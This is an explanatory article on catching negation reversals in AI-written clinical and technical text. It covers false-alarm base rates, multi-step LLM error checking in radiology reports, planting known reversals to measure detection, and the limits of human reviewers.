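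Copying sentences from the source can also fail. Someone has to choose the sentences, and a rule that selects only those with "not" or "no" would miss "Avoid aspirin". A copied sentence can mislead if the source withdraws it later or if the next sentence begins "Unless". Copying doesn't work directly for translations, but a manufacturer can have a translator approve a fixed set of warnings once and reuse them in every manual.

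### Why most alarms are false

The share of sentences that are reversed affects a checker's usefulness as much as its accuracy does. Let r be that share, d the share of reversals that the checker catches, and w the share of correct sentences that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)w)

In the study of GPT-4's clinical notes, r was 0.43%, so 10,000 sentences would contain 43 reversals and 9,957 sentences without one.

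| Reversals caught (d) | Correct sentences flagged (w) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 39 | 498 | 7% |
| 100% | 5% | 43 | 498 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 39 | 50 | 44% |

Catching every reversal would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, whereas cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it sixfold. At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would need about four and a half hours to check the alarms in the first row and 45 minutes to check those in the third.

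This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain so many errors. If half the sentences in a test were reversed, 95% of the alarms from the checker in the first row would be correct.

*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection on 1,000 real radiology reports with no planted errors. It looked for mistakes within each report, such as a wrong location or measurement, not for reversals between two texts. With a single prompt for the whole task, OpenAI's o3 model raised 12 true alarms and 179 false ones, so 6.3% of its alarms were correct. In an earlier test of GPT-4 on 10,000 reports, 6% of alarms were correct.

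They then split the work into three steps. A small model removed headers and other irrelevant text, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 checked each one again in a separate prompt to reject false alarms. This left 14 true alarms and 74 false ones, so 15.9% were right. The three-step version also cost less to run, mainly because o3 had less text to read and partly because the last step covered only the listed errors. Kim and colleagues reviewed only the flagged reports, so the share of errors that each method missed is unknown.

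In a sample of 30 of the remaining false alarms, 16 were caused by wording that differed but meant the same. Oksanen's Finnish alarms had a similar cause. The best way to reduce false alarms is therefore probably to give the checker many examples of correct rewording, including antonyms and double negatives, not just more examples of errors.

### Where to check

Checking fewer sentences also reduces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences concern allergies, medicines and instructions to the patient, and 30 of the 43 reversals are among them. If the checker with the 5% false alarm rate checked only those, it would raise 27 true alarms and about 49 false ones, so 36% of its alarms would be correct. Checking all 10,000 would find 39 reversals but raise about ten times as many false alarms.

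The numbers are invented, but reversals do seem to cluster. In the study of GPT-4's notes, most were in the section on the patient's plan, where an error can also do the most harm. Reviewers should use the source as well as the output to choose what to check, because a prohibition that has lost its "not" no longer looks like a prohibition in the output.

The right setting depends on how much harm a missed reversal could do. For a hospital discharge letter, 12 or 13 false alarms per reversal may be acceptable if each takes a few seconds to dismiss. That would be too many for a newsletter, where checking a small random sample might be enough to show whether the model is getting worse.

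### Seeding known reversals

An organisation can measure d by planting reversals in copies of its own documents and counting how many the checker finds. To measure the share of alarms that are right, it needs a person to review the alarms raised on unaltered text. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did both for an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and reviewers confirmed 263 of its 316 alarms on 60 real papers, or 83%. That share is far higher than for the radiology alarms, partly because the papers contained over four confirmed mistakes each.

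The planted reversals should resemble the ones the model makes, including sweeping denials and lost retractions as well as dropped cues. They should also differ from the checker's training examples. Oksanen's trained checker had learned to spot particular kinds of change more than to compare numbers. It found most numbers that were ten times too large but only 4% to 55% of those ten times too small, and it never noticed when a torque in "Nm" had become "N".

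Each planted reversal needs checking too. In a sample from 16 of Oksanen's languages, 3 of 48 removed negations were invalid. In Czech and Slovenian, removing "ne" can leave a word such as "nobody" that keeps the sentence negative. A checker that correctly didn't flag such a sentence would be marked as missing a reversal.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 60 planted reversals, a measured rate of 90% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 95%. The planted copies must also stay out of the live system, or readers could see false statements.

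### How well people catch reversals

All these methods end with human review, but no published study appears to have measured how often reviewers catch reversals in fluent text. Evidence about other errors suggests that review helps a lot but is far from perfect.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so those errors were probably easier to notice than a fluent reversal. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that even experienced radiologists who double-check reports miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors.

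In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors worked from a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. They knew a model had written the draft, but only five removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. This was a single error, and the model had invented treatment rather than reversed a statement.

Reviewers also tend to judge a text as a whole. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled as faithful to their source. Five model judges all flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the dataset. A manual check confirmed that some of the flagged sentences contained errors the human labellers had missed. Reviewers should therefore judge each claim separately.

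*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* suggests that doctors may need access to the source to verify a summary, and warns that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. To find prohibitions that a summary has dropped, the reviewer needs a list of the prohibitions in the source.

Too many false alarms can undo the benefit. Kim and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which radiologists learn to ignore alerts. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* describes a similar loss of trust when up to 40% of highlighted terms in radiology reports are false alarms. In the base-rate example, 93% of alarms were false.

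An organisation can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its software, by planting reversals in practice documents. The share of reversals removed is the checker's detection rate multiplied by the reviewer's. If the checker catches 90% of reversals and the reviewer recognises 80% of the true alarms, together they remove 72%, and 12 of the 43 reversals in 10,000 sentences still reach the reader.
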